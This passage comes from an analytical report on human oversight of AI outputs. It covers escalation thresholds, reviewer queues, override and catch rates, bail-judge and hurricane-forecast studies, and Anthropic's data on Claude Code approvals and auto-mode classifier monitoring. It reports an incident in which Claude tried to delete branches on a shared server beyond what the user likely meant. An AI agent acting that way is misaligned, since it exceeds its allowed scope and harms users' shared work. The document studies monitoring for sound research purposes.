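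Many of the reasons students gave were shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some rejected all four flawed suggestions with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". Requiring reasons may have worked partly by slowing students down. Among those who didn't accept everything, the median decision time for the eight suggestions rose from about two minutes to five.

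Tao and colleagues required reasons for accepting the output as well as for rejecting it. If a system requires a reason only for overrides, accepting is easier, which could increase unthinking approval. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation of psychologists working with a diagnostic AI, a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's output with only a small delay. Results from simulated clinicians are weak evidence about real ones, but hospital records also show that effort alone doesn't guarantee careful reasons.

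Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a single rule-based program at a Japanese university hospital. When it flagged two drugs that should not be combined, doctors had to get a password from a pharmacist and select a reason to prescribe them anyway. This resembles requiring a second person's approval, although the records don't show what the pharmacists and doctors discussed.

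Over a year, doctors overrode 111 of 170 alerts (65.3%), within the range of 49% to 96% that an earlier review found for drug alerts. They gave "others" as the reason for nearly all the overrides. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many overrides the password prevented. The high rate also doesn't prove that the doctors were wrong, since Nasuhara and colleagues found no recorded incidents from the drug interactions among these patients.

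A randomised trial in the United States compared two alerts for clinicians prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can cause severe bleeding when taken with it. According to HCPLive, some clinicians had to call the pharmacy before they could prescribe the combination, while others saw a warning they could easily dismiss. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, reports that clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of the alerts that required a call, compared with 13.5% of the dismissible warnings.

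The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had not received a drug when they needed it, though none came to harm. The phone call strongly discouraged overrides, but it also obstructed some that patients needed. Requiring a second signature carries the same risk if the second person is hard to reach, so urgent cases need a faster way to override.

### What happens when nobody responds

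Every system that escalates cases needs a default for those the reviewer doesn't reach in time. The system can release the combined output, hold it, or fall back to a safer answer prepared in advance.

Releasing the output suits an accurate ensemble whose mistakes are easy to reverse. But silence then counts as approval, so an overloaded reviewer ends up approving everything. Holding the output suits cases where waiting does little harm. A fallback answer suits cases where one kind of error is much less serious than another. In the lease example, the fallback might be that the tenant should get legal advice before giving notice.

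The river-temperature penalties (100 units for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm) show how to compare the three. If the ensemble predicts "safe" with a 5% chance of being wrong, releasing that prediction has an expected penalty of 5 units. Falling back to "too warm" incurs 3 units in the 95% of cases where the prediction was right, an expected penalty of 2.85. At a 2% chance of error, release has the lower expected penalty, at 2 units against 2.94.

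Suppose each hour of waiting adds one unit of loss and a reviewer who never errs will eventually respond. In the 5% case, holding gives the lowest loss if the answer comes within 2.85 hours. If it comes later, the fallback would have been better. A system can therefore combine defaults by holding a case for a fixed time and then falling back.

Holding is not always safe. Self-driving cars generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure what to do, the safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025). On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for confirmation created a backlog, and some delayed responses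 added to the congestion.

Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco listed three events in which self-driving cars directly affected the fire department's response. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo said the surge during the outage also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, the people who most needed to intervene.

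These were single driving systems asking for confirmation, but an ensemble that holds uncertain outputs could fail in the same way. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. In effect, this changed which cases the cars escalate. Koopman blamed Waymo's management of its operations rather than the cars' software.

### How waiting time depends on the escalation threshold

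Suppose one reviewer takes two minutes per case on average, and can therefore handle 30 cases an hour. If cases arrive at random, the average time from escalation to decision, in hours, is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

where μ is the number of cases the reviewer can handle in an hour, here 30, and λ is the number that arrive.

| Cases per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average time to decision | Average cases waiting or under review | Cases taking over 30 minutes |
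|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 | Under 0.1% |
| 25 | 83% | 12 minutes | 5 | 8% |
| 28 | 93% | 30 minutes | 14 | 37% |

These times include the two-minute review. Delays grow quickly as the reviewer nears full capacity because the reviewer can't save idle minutes for later. When several cases arrive together, a reviewer with few spare minutes takes a long time to clear them.

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that one reviewer takes cases in order without breaks and that no case leaves the queue early. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average at 28 cases an hour would be 16 minutes instead of 30. The figures are long-run averages. If the reviewer starts each day with an empty queue, times would be shorter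 at first, because a long queue takes many hours to build up.

The power cut violated the assumption of independent arrivals, since it made many cars request help at once. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Similar surges occur with ensembles if the members handle a new type of question poorly, or if a software update makes them disagree more often.

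The escalation threshold determines how many cases reach the reviewer. If the ensemble produces 200 outputs an hour, escalating 12.5% of them sends the reviewer 25 cases and gives an average time of 12 minutes. Escalating 14% sends 28 cases and raises the average to 30 minutes. At 15%, or 30 cases an hour, the reviewer has no spare capacity and the queue grows without limit. To keep the average at ten minutes, the operator can escalate at most 24 cases an hour, or 12%. A threshold based only on how many cases a reviewer can handle in a day would not account for these delays.

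Other design choices use up the same capacity. If requiring a reason lengthened the average review from 2 to 2.4 minutes, the reviewer could handle only 25 cases an hour. With 24 arriving, the average time would rise from ten minutes to an hour. Sending cases back to the models also adds work. If 25 new cases arrive each hour and one in ten reviews ends with the case going back, the average time rises from 12 to 30 minutes, even if the models respond instantly. If 28 cases arrive each hour and none are sent back, adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the average time from 30 minutes to about 2.6.

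### When human review is too slow

A delay of minutes for human review matters little when decisions follow a schedule of several hours, as at hurricane centres, but a system that must act in seconds leaves no time for review before release. Research on cars that drive themselves but sometimes hand control back to the driver shows how quickly people can respond. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

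In one analysis of 520 cases from the literature, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another analysis of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Some drivers usually take much longer than average, so a time limit based on the average would give them too little time.

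A driver may start to steer before understanding the situation. Researchers often give drivers seven seconds to take over, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 230 metres, but one study found that drivers were still poorly aware of their surroundings with that limit. The studies that Liang and colleagues compared recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, these limits left six seconds after the driver had taken over.

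Giving drivers more time helps only up to a point, because they may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long the driver will need in the current conditions and add a margin. An ensemble could similarly give people more time to review a long report than a yes-or-no answer.

A reviewer would usually need longer than a driver, who is already in the seat and knows how to brake, because the reviewer may have to read several arguments before deciding. For actions that must happen within seconds, people can instead set the rules in advance, let a controlling program apply them, and review the results afterwards.

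### Who has priority when a person and a program disagree

When a person and a program can both intervene, they may give opposite instructions with no time to resolve the conflict. This happened on 1 July 2002 near Überlingen in southern Germany, when a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes. The case involved a conventional warning system, not AI models. This account follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

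Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. When two equipped aircraft come too close, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev crew |
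| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. On the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned role twice pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the captain trusted the controller. The controller didn't know that TCAS had issued any instructions, because the system did not send them to the ground automatically.

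The rules were unclear about whether pilots should follow air traffic control or TCAS when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but the operator's rules prohibited manoeuvres that went against TCAS. The BFU found the international and national regulations incomplete and "partially contradictory". It also blamed the late instruction from the controller, who was working alone at two workstations, and the managers who had tolerated such staffing for years.

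Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS instructions, whatever a controller says before, during or after them, unless doing so is too dangerous. TCAS gets priority because it coordinates both aircraft. If one crew disobeys, the other crew's correct response can make a collision more likely.

The same conflict could arise in an ensemble if a reviewer approves a payment while a controlling program blocks it. Priority should go to whichever has the better information in the time available, and the operator has to decide this for each type of case before a conflict occurs. Überlingen doesn't show that the program should always take priority, because TCAS had a record of its instructions to both crews, whereas a reviewer who has just phoned the supplier may have more information than a payment filter.

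A simple rule for payments is that either the reviewer or the program can stop a transaction, but both must agree to release it. This rule works only if one action is clearly safer than the other. At Überlingen, neither climbing nor descending was safe by itself, because the right choice depended on what the other aircraft did. In cases like that, everyone has to follow the same source of instructions and be able to see which instructions it has issued.

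## How often people intervene and what they catch

A reviewer with good controls and enough time may still let wrong outputs through. To find out whether this is happening, an operator needs to distinguish the override rate from the error rate and the catch rate. The error rate is how often the output is wrong, and so how often a perfect reviewer would replace it. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops, whether or not the replacement is right. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 100 answers were wrong, an error rate of 10%. The reviewer overrode 60 answers, an override rate of 6%, and 45 of those were wrong, so the catch rate was 45 out of 100, or 45%.

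The error rate is only a rough guide to how often people should override the combined output. When one kind of error does more harm than another, as with the river temperatures, people can be right to change an output that is probably correct.

Let a be the accuracy of the combined output, k the catch rate and d the chance that the reviewer overrides a right output. The override rate is then

$$r = (1-a)\,k + a\,d$$

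An operator who knows only r can't work out the other three. The table shows two invented systems with the same override rate.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Good ensemble, careful reviewer | Poor ensemble, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 18 | 25 |
| Right outputs overridden | 12 | 5 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 12.5% |
| Wrong outputs released | 2 | 175 |

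A log of overrides would contain 30 entries in either case. A low override rate can therefore mean that the ensemble is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped reading its output.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Some of the best data on low intervention rates come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask users to approve commands before it ran them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of these permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. These users were giving one agent permission to act, not reviewing the combined answer of several models, so applying the results to an ensemble is an extrapolation.

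Users evidently don't approve everything they see. The lower approval rate for plans doesn't prove that users read them more carefully than commands. A plan contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject a sound one after changing their mind. The 97% approval rate for commands doesn't prove carelessness either, since most commands are probably safe.

An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%. The rejection rate therefore fell from 7% to 3% between the two posts. It's impossible to tell from the rates alone whether the agent proposed fewer bad commands, users paid less attention, or Anthropic counted differently.

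To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode", which checks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

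Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, though, since testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on. The decline may partly reflect differences between testers, if the ones who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

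These testers would have added little to the classifier. They stopped only six of the 116 commands that it missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring both a tester and the classifier to approve each command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The 13.6% figure may not hold for ordinary users. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so mistakes would have done them little harm, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands they rejected, so d is unknown and the break-even condition can't show whether their interventions did more good than harm. Anthropic published the results when it made auto mode the default, so it was also justifying a product change.

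Even if the 13.6% held for ordinary users, we could infer little from it about how often Claude proposes dangerous commands. With a 3% rejection rate, the share of dangerous commands could be anywhere from zero to 22%, depending on how many of the rejected commands were safe.

Data from real use also support the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is less decisive because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

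Approval rates also leave out the prompts that users have switched off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point skipped permission checks altogether or turned off the prompts for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### Why approvals can fall while interruptions rise

A user can also supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. But interruptions also become more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the work an agent does from when it starts until it stops.

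Interruptions can become more common as more people turn approvals off. Someone who reviews each command before it runs can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they turn approvals off, they have to interrupt to stop a bad command.

A rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Suppose the share of sessions without approvals rose from 20% to 40% but people's habits in each mode stayed the same. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt about 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't. (This treats shares of sessions as shares of turns.) A gap that wide is possible, but Anthropic also suggests that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more input, and have a better sense of when to step in.

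People often interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

The intervention rate is easier to interpret alongside a measure of results. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it more likely that people intervened less because there was less to correct. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, so the evidence isn't independent.

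Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring actively. That is plausible, but the study didn't count the harmful actions these users missed, so the share they caught is unknown. Programmers can test an agent's work by running it, but Anthropic expects this kind of supervision to develop more slowly in fields where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it.

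### Judges who override often

American judges reject far more of the advice they receive. In some courts, a program scores a defendant's risk from facts such as age and criminal record, then makes a recommendation to the judge, who decides. Most of these programs are simple points systems, and each is a single model rather than an ensemble. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in their research review, *Man and Machine*, that judges often override the recommendations and that the programs have at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

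*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which provides the review's strongest evidence. Judges there chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. They saw the program's recommendation in 948 randomly chosen cases and not in another 943.

Judges departed from the recommendation in 24.5% of cases when they saw it, and their decisions differed from it in 30.1% of cases when they didn't. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's figure of 70% agreement matches the cases in which judges had not seen the recommendation.) So most of the departures would have occurred anyway, and showing the recommendation removed fewer than one in five of the disagreements that would have existed without it. Comparing the two rates separates real agreement from deference, which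 an override rate alone can't do.

Showing judges the program's recommendation did not change how often they were wrong. Their power to override it protected accuracy, because always following the program would have produced more errors than the judges made, at least in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. The program was especially likely to recommend cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble if released.

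Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a much less favourable result for most judges. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, but the rate depended heavily on what the program recommended. The next table compares their override rate with the rates from Dane County and Claude Code.

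| What people could reject | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, single commands | 3% |
| Claude Code, plans | 39% |
| Dane County, signature bond | 11% |
| Dane County, cash bail | 48% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, release | 12% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, detention | 54% |

In both courts, judges rejected harsh recommendations more than four times as often as lenient ones, a difference an operator couldn't see from the overall rejection rate alone.

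Angelova and colleagues assessed the quality of the overrides by comparing each judge with the program at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or faced a new arrest, then compared this with the record of the people the judge actually released. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done, so they extrapolated from the most lenient judges. This works because cases reached the judges almost at random.

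About 90% of the judges did worse than the program, and their decisions raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than a random choice would have, with a standard error of 14 points. The other 10% did better than the program. Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often judges overrode the program and how well they did, so the override rate was a poor guide to skill even in the field.

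The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which leaves out errors that come from a program being too strict or too lenient. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the recommendations as they stood, which were stricter than the judges' decisions. The courts and programs also differed. If reviewers of an ensemble mostly override in one direction, the operator should check whether a threshold is wrong before concluding that the reviewers are better or worse than the models.

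The evidence on race is mixed. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that sentencing judges departed systematically from the recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, departures associated with a defendant's age, marital status or employment were lenient, while Black defendants received longer sentences. This may reflect bias, but a correlation can't prove it. In the bail study, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the program did among defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, and more accurate judges tended to be fairer. In Dane County, showing the recommendation made no detectable difference to accuracy for any racial group.

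### Why people intervene too little or too much

Several causes can produce the same override rate, and they call for different remedies. The table lists what an operator would expect to see under each cause.

| Cause | Usual effect on overrides | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Fewer | The catch rate falls as a session goes on |
| Rare errors | Fewer | The catch rate rises when more outputs are wrong |
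| Trust in automation | Fewer | Reviewers decide differently if they haven't seen the output |
| Distrust of automation | More | Reviewers override right outputs almost as often as wrong ones |
| Workload | Fewer | The catch rate falls on busy days |
| Private information | More | Overrides are right more often than the outputs they replace |

The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with habituation, the loss of attention that comes with repetition. When errors are rare, even an alert reviewer can catch a smaller share of them. Suppose 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones look odd to the reviewer. If 20% of all outputs are wrong, an odd-looking output is wrong 80% of the time, so overriding it makes sense. If only 1% are wrong, an odd-looking output is wrong just 14% of the time. A reviewer who can't investigate further should then override it only if missing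 an error does more than about six times as much harm as spoiling a right answer. If the two are equally harmful, the reviewer should let every output pass and will catch no errors.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output when other available information should also count. The deference to unanimous AI panels described earlier may be one form of it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance among judges and cite Stevenson and Doleac's evidence that the recommendations influenced judges less over time. Anthropic's testers are harder to classify, because someone who approves a command without reading it may do so out of boredom rather than trust.

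Distrust leads reviewers to override more often, but they don't necessarily catch more errors. Someone who dislikes the system and overrides it at random will stop right and wrong outputs at the same rate, which lowers accuracy whenever the system is right more often than not. Many of the bail judges may have overridden the program so often because they overrated information it didn't use, rather than because they distrusted it.

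In the bail study, the more and less accurate judges overrode similar numbers and kinds of cases. They seem to have differed in how they used private information, meaning facts that the judge has and the program doesn't use. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else accused of serious violence while on release. Having extra facts therefore doesn't guarantee better overrides, because some of those facts are noise.

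A heavy workload doesn't always lead to few overrides, even though it leaves less time for each case and makes it tempting to accept the screen's recommendation. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, and they still rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain.

Some overrides have little to do with whether the output is right. Judges may have aims that the program leaves out, which is how Stevenson and Doleac interpret the pattern in sentencing. They may also worry about blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, but misconduct rates barely changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation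 increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. This is consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge, for example by shielding the judge from some of the blame if a released defendant reoffends.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Most of these studies measure decisions and provide little information about what the work is like. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors oversaw a single AI assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on the assistant's behaviour. They reviewed the conversations afterwards, so they could not override an answer before a student saw it.

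The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they did the job, but they called it tiring, boring and "like a chore". This was partly because the work was repetitive and partly because they couldn't see whether their feedback had any effect. For most of the study it had none, since the researchers used it only once, in week 9, to revise the assistant's instructions. Limiting the number of cases is therefore not enough to keep reviewers engaged if their work seems to have no effect.

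The tutors also lacked an agreed standard for what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that they had judged the same behaviour to be a problem in one chat and the opposite in another. The lack of a standard affects morale, and it also makes a catch rate meaningless, because no one has decided what counts as an error. Faas and colleagues argue that a better interface can help reviewers discuss the standard, but the teaching team or the organisation deploying the system has to set it.

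In week 9, the researchers also added several features to the interface. Seven of the eight tutors valued a filter that let them choose which conversations to read, and a page for sharing interesting cases gave them a sense of community. They still doubted whether the feedback mattered, but they had the new features for only about three weeks. The study suggests why reviewers might lose interest, but it does not show how much accuracy suffers when they do, because it did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught.

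Several tutors enjoyed the work because they learned from it, including from how the assistant answered. But Faas and colleagues warn that reviewers who learn from a system may come to judge it by its own standards, which would make them less useful as an independent check.

### Asking for fewer and larger decisions

One remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people about plans instead of single steps. The gap between 3% and 39% suggests that people engage more with plans, but nobody tested whether they catch more errors in them.

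A person who approves a whole plan can also miss a harmful step in it. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. Claude also found branches on the shared server and tried to delete a batch of them, although the user may have meant only the local copies. A plan to clean up old branches would have looked harmless. Approving plans therefore works best if a controlling program still checks each step.

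In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode's classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer approach, and the user takes over only after repeated blocks. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

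Filtering cases also helps by making errors more common among those that reach the reviewer. In the example of the odd-looking outputs, raising the share of wrong outputs from 1% to 20% raised the chance that an odd-looking one was wrong from 14% to 80%. A reviewer who rightly ignored such signs before could now act on them. But nobody checks the cases that the filter releases, so the operator still needs random audits.

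The tutors also proposed reducing repetition by grouping similar conversations and giving feedback once per group. With an ensemble, a reviewer could decide once how to treat a common type of lease clause instead of correcting 40 answers about it, though a mistake in that decision would affect all 40.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

An operator can measure the catch rate directly by inserting outputs that are known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer stops. With the catch rate k and the false override rate d, the operator can also estimate how often the ensemble errs, by rearranging the earlier formula:

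$$1-a = \frac{r-d}{k-d}$$

The same override rate can correspond to very different error rates, depending on what share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches. Suppose a reviewer overrides 3% of all outputs and 1% of correct ones. If the tests show that the reviewer catches 60% of wrong outputs, about 3.4% of the ensemble's outputs are wrong. If the tests show that the reviewer catches only 14%, about 15% are wrong.

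Measuring d requires mixing in outputs known to be right. Without them, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The tests also need to be fairly large. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 60%, but the 95% interval is 36% to 81%. Catching 60 of 100 narrows the interval to about 50% to 70%. At one planted error a day, reaching 100 would take about five months, so the operator may have to pool results from several reviewers.

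The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones. The dangerous commands Anthropic planted were obvious once read, whereas real ones can be subtle. In most of the real cases Anthropic examined that its classifier had missed, the danger was plain but it was unclear whether the user had consented to it. Invented mistakes would probably be too easy to spot in an ensemble's output, since the errors that survive a vote are often ones that several models share. Past combined outputs that later proved wrong would make a better test, provided the reviewer hasn't seen them before.

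A planted error can do harm if the reviewer misses it, so the system has to withdraw it after the reviewer's decision, whatever that is. Planted errors also take up review time. If they are frequent, errors become more common than in normal work, and reviewers may catch a larger share of them during the test than they normally would. Reviewers who know about the tests might reasonably be expected to pay more attention, but Anthropic's experiment planted only one command per session, so it can't show whether regular testing has that effect.

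### Rotating and choosing reviewers

None of these studies tested rotation, in which reviewers swap tasks before their attention fades. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much it could help. If fatigue caused the whole decline over a session, replacing tired reviewers with fresh ones would raise the catch rate from about 5% to about 17%, which would still miss about five of every six dangerous commands. Each new reviewer also has to learn the context, and more reviewers without a shared standard will make less consistent decisions.

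Choosing reviewers by their record may help more. In the bail study, a judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one percentage point above the program's in the first half of their cases averaged 0.69 points above it in the second half. Skill at overriding therefore seems fairly stable, so an organisation could reserve the final decision for people who have shown it.

Finding those people takes a lot of data. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, most individual estimates were too imprecise to identify good judges reliably. Experience, gender, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict who would do well. The only significant predictor was a background in law enforcement, and former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

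## Recording overrides and measuring their effect

To find out which reviewers are good, or whether overriding helps at all, an operator needs a record of each case that someone can score later. Even if no law requires one, the record needs enough detail to reconstruct what the reviewer knew and did. The table gives a record for the lease example, with invented details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
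| Members' answers and versions | A, B and C: yes. D and E: no. Exact version of each model |
| Aggregation rule | Majority vote |
| Combined output | The tenant can leave early |
| What the reviewer saw | The 3–2 vote and D's quotation of clause 14 |
| Time taken | 4 minutes |
| Override | Yes |
| Reason | Clause 14 forbids leaving in the first year |
| Final output | The tenant can't leave early |
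| Later outcome | Two months later, a lawyer confirms the reviewer's reading |

The operator needs to record the same items when the reviewer accepts the combined output. The operator should log cases separately if the system released the output by default because the reviewer never responded. Otherwise, these cases look like approvals. Noting why the system escalated each case also helps, because the operator can then score random audits separately.

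Useful reasons for overrides are hard to collect. Doctors at the Japanese hospital described earlier gave "others" as the reason for nearly all of theirs. If the record includes a clause number or a note of a phone call, a later reader can check the reason.

Version numbers matter because developers change models while people are using them. In August 2026, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts corrected its AI weather model. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the correction cut the model's errors in predicting storm strength by a factor of three in tests on 2025 data. Anyone who scored the model over the whole season without noting the version would average the results of two quite different versions.

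### Keeping the output that nobody released

A system that stores only final outputs loses the combined output whenever a reviewer replaces it. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the 60 overrides produced 35 right answers and 25 wrong ones. If each question has only one right answer, the 35 must be rescues. But without the original outputs, nobody can tell how many of the 25 wrong answers replaced right ones. The overrides could have raised accuracy by anywhere from 1 to 3.5 percentage points, and the true figure of 2 can't be recovered. With long written answers, two different texts can both be good, so even the rescues would be uncertain.

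Running the models again later may not reproduce their original outputs. A developer may have changed or withdrawn one of them, and many models answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

### How hurricane forecasters keep score

The US National Hurricane Center has kept scores like these for decades. Its forecasters consult many weather models and several combinations of them, then issue their own official forecast. The center's digital records of errors in its official forecasts go back to 1970 for storm tracks and 1990 for storm strength. The center also scores the models, so its records allow a rare comparison, over many cases, between people and the combined output of a true ensemble.

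*National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the forecasting process and scores the forecasts from the 2025 season. Forecasters issue a new forecast every six hours, giving the storm's position and maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. They have three hours to prepare it. For example, the cycle that starts at 12:00 UTC ends with a public forecast at 15:00.

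The 12:00 run of the main US weather model, the GFS, finishes at about 16:00, too late for forecasters to use. They use its 06:00 run instead, which a program shifts so that its prediction for 12:00 matches where the storm was at that time. The centre scores this adjusted version because it is the one the forecasters had. An operator scoring an ensemble should likewise use the combined output that the reviewer saw, not one from a later, better model.

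The National Hurricane Center calls its combined forecasts consensus aids. The simplest kind is an average. According to the center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, the track average for the Atlantic, TVCA, has six possible member models in 2026 and needs at least two of them. A corrected consensus called HCCA weights its members by past performance and is meant to remove their biases. If a model usually places storms too far east, for example, HCCA can move its forecast west before combining it with the others.

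Forecasters adjust this guidance but have no single default to override, because there are several consensus aids and none goes out automatically if the forecaster does nothing. In a discussion of the storm Iselle in August 2026, the National Hurricane Center noted that the models had shifted left and that it had moved its official track with them, to a position between HCCA and Google DeepMind's forecast. The discussion records the reason for the change, but the change can't be classified as an override or an acceptance. The centre therefore has no override rate, and it measures how far each forecast was from what happened instead of counting rescues and regressions.

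The centre scores its forecasts against the "best track", a record of each storm's position and strength that it prepares afterwards. When forecasters issue a special advisory between the regular ones, the centre still scores the original forecast, so the correction doesn't remove the original error from the scores.

### Errors, skill and the choice of baseline

A season of erratic storms produces large errors even if the forecasters do well. The centre allows for this by calculating skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error $e_f$ is smaller than the error $e_b$ of a baseline:

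$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

For tracks, the baseline is a program called CLIPER5, which projects the storm's path from its recent movement and from past storms, using no data on the current state of the atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official 48-hour forecast was off by 53.4 nautical miles on average and CLIPER5 by 190.6, so the skill was 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6 = 72.0%.

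Forecasts of storm strength in 2025 show why a manager needs the baseline, and not just the errors, to judge whether forecasters are getting worse. At 48 hours, the average official error was 13.7 knots, 37% higher than the average for the previous five years. But the baseline's error rose by 40%, so skill went up slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%.

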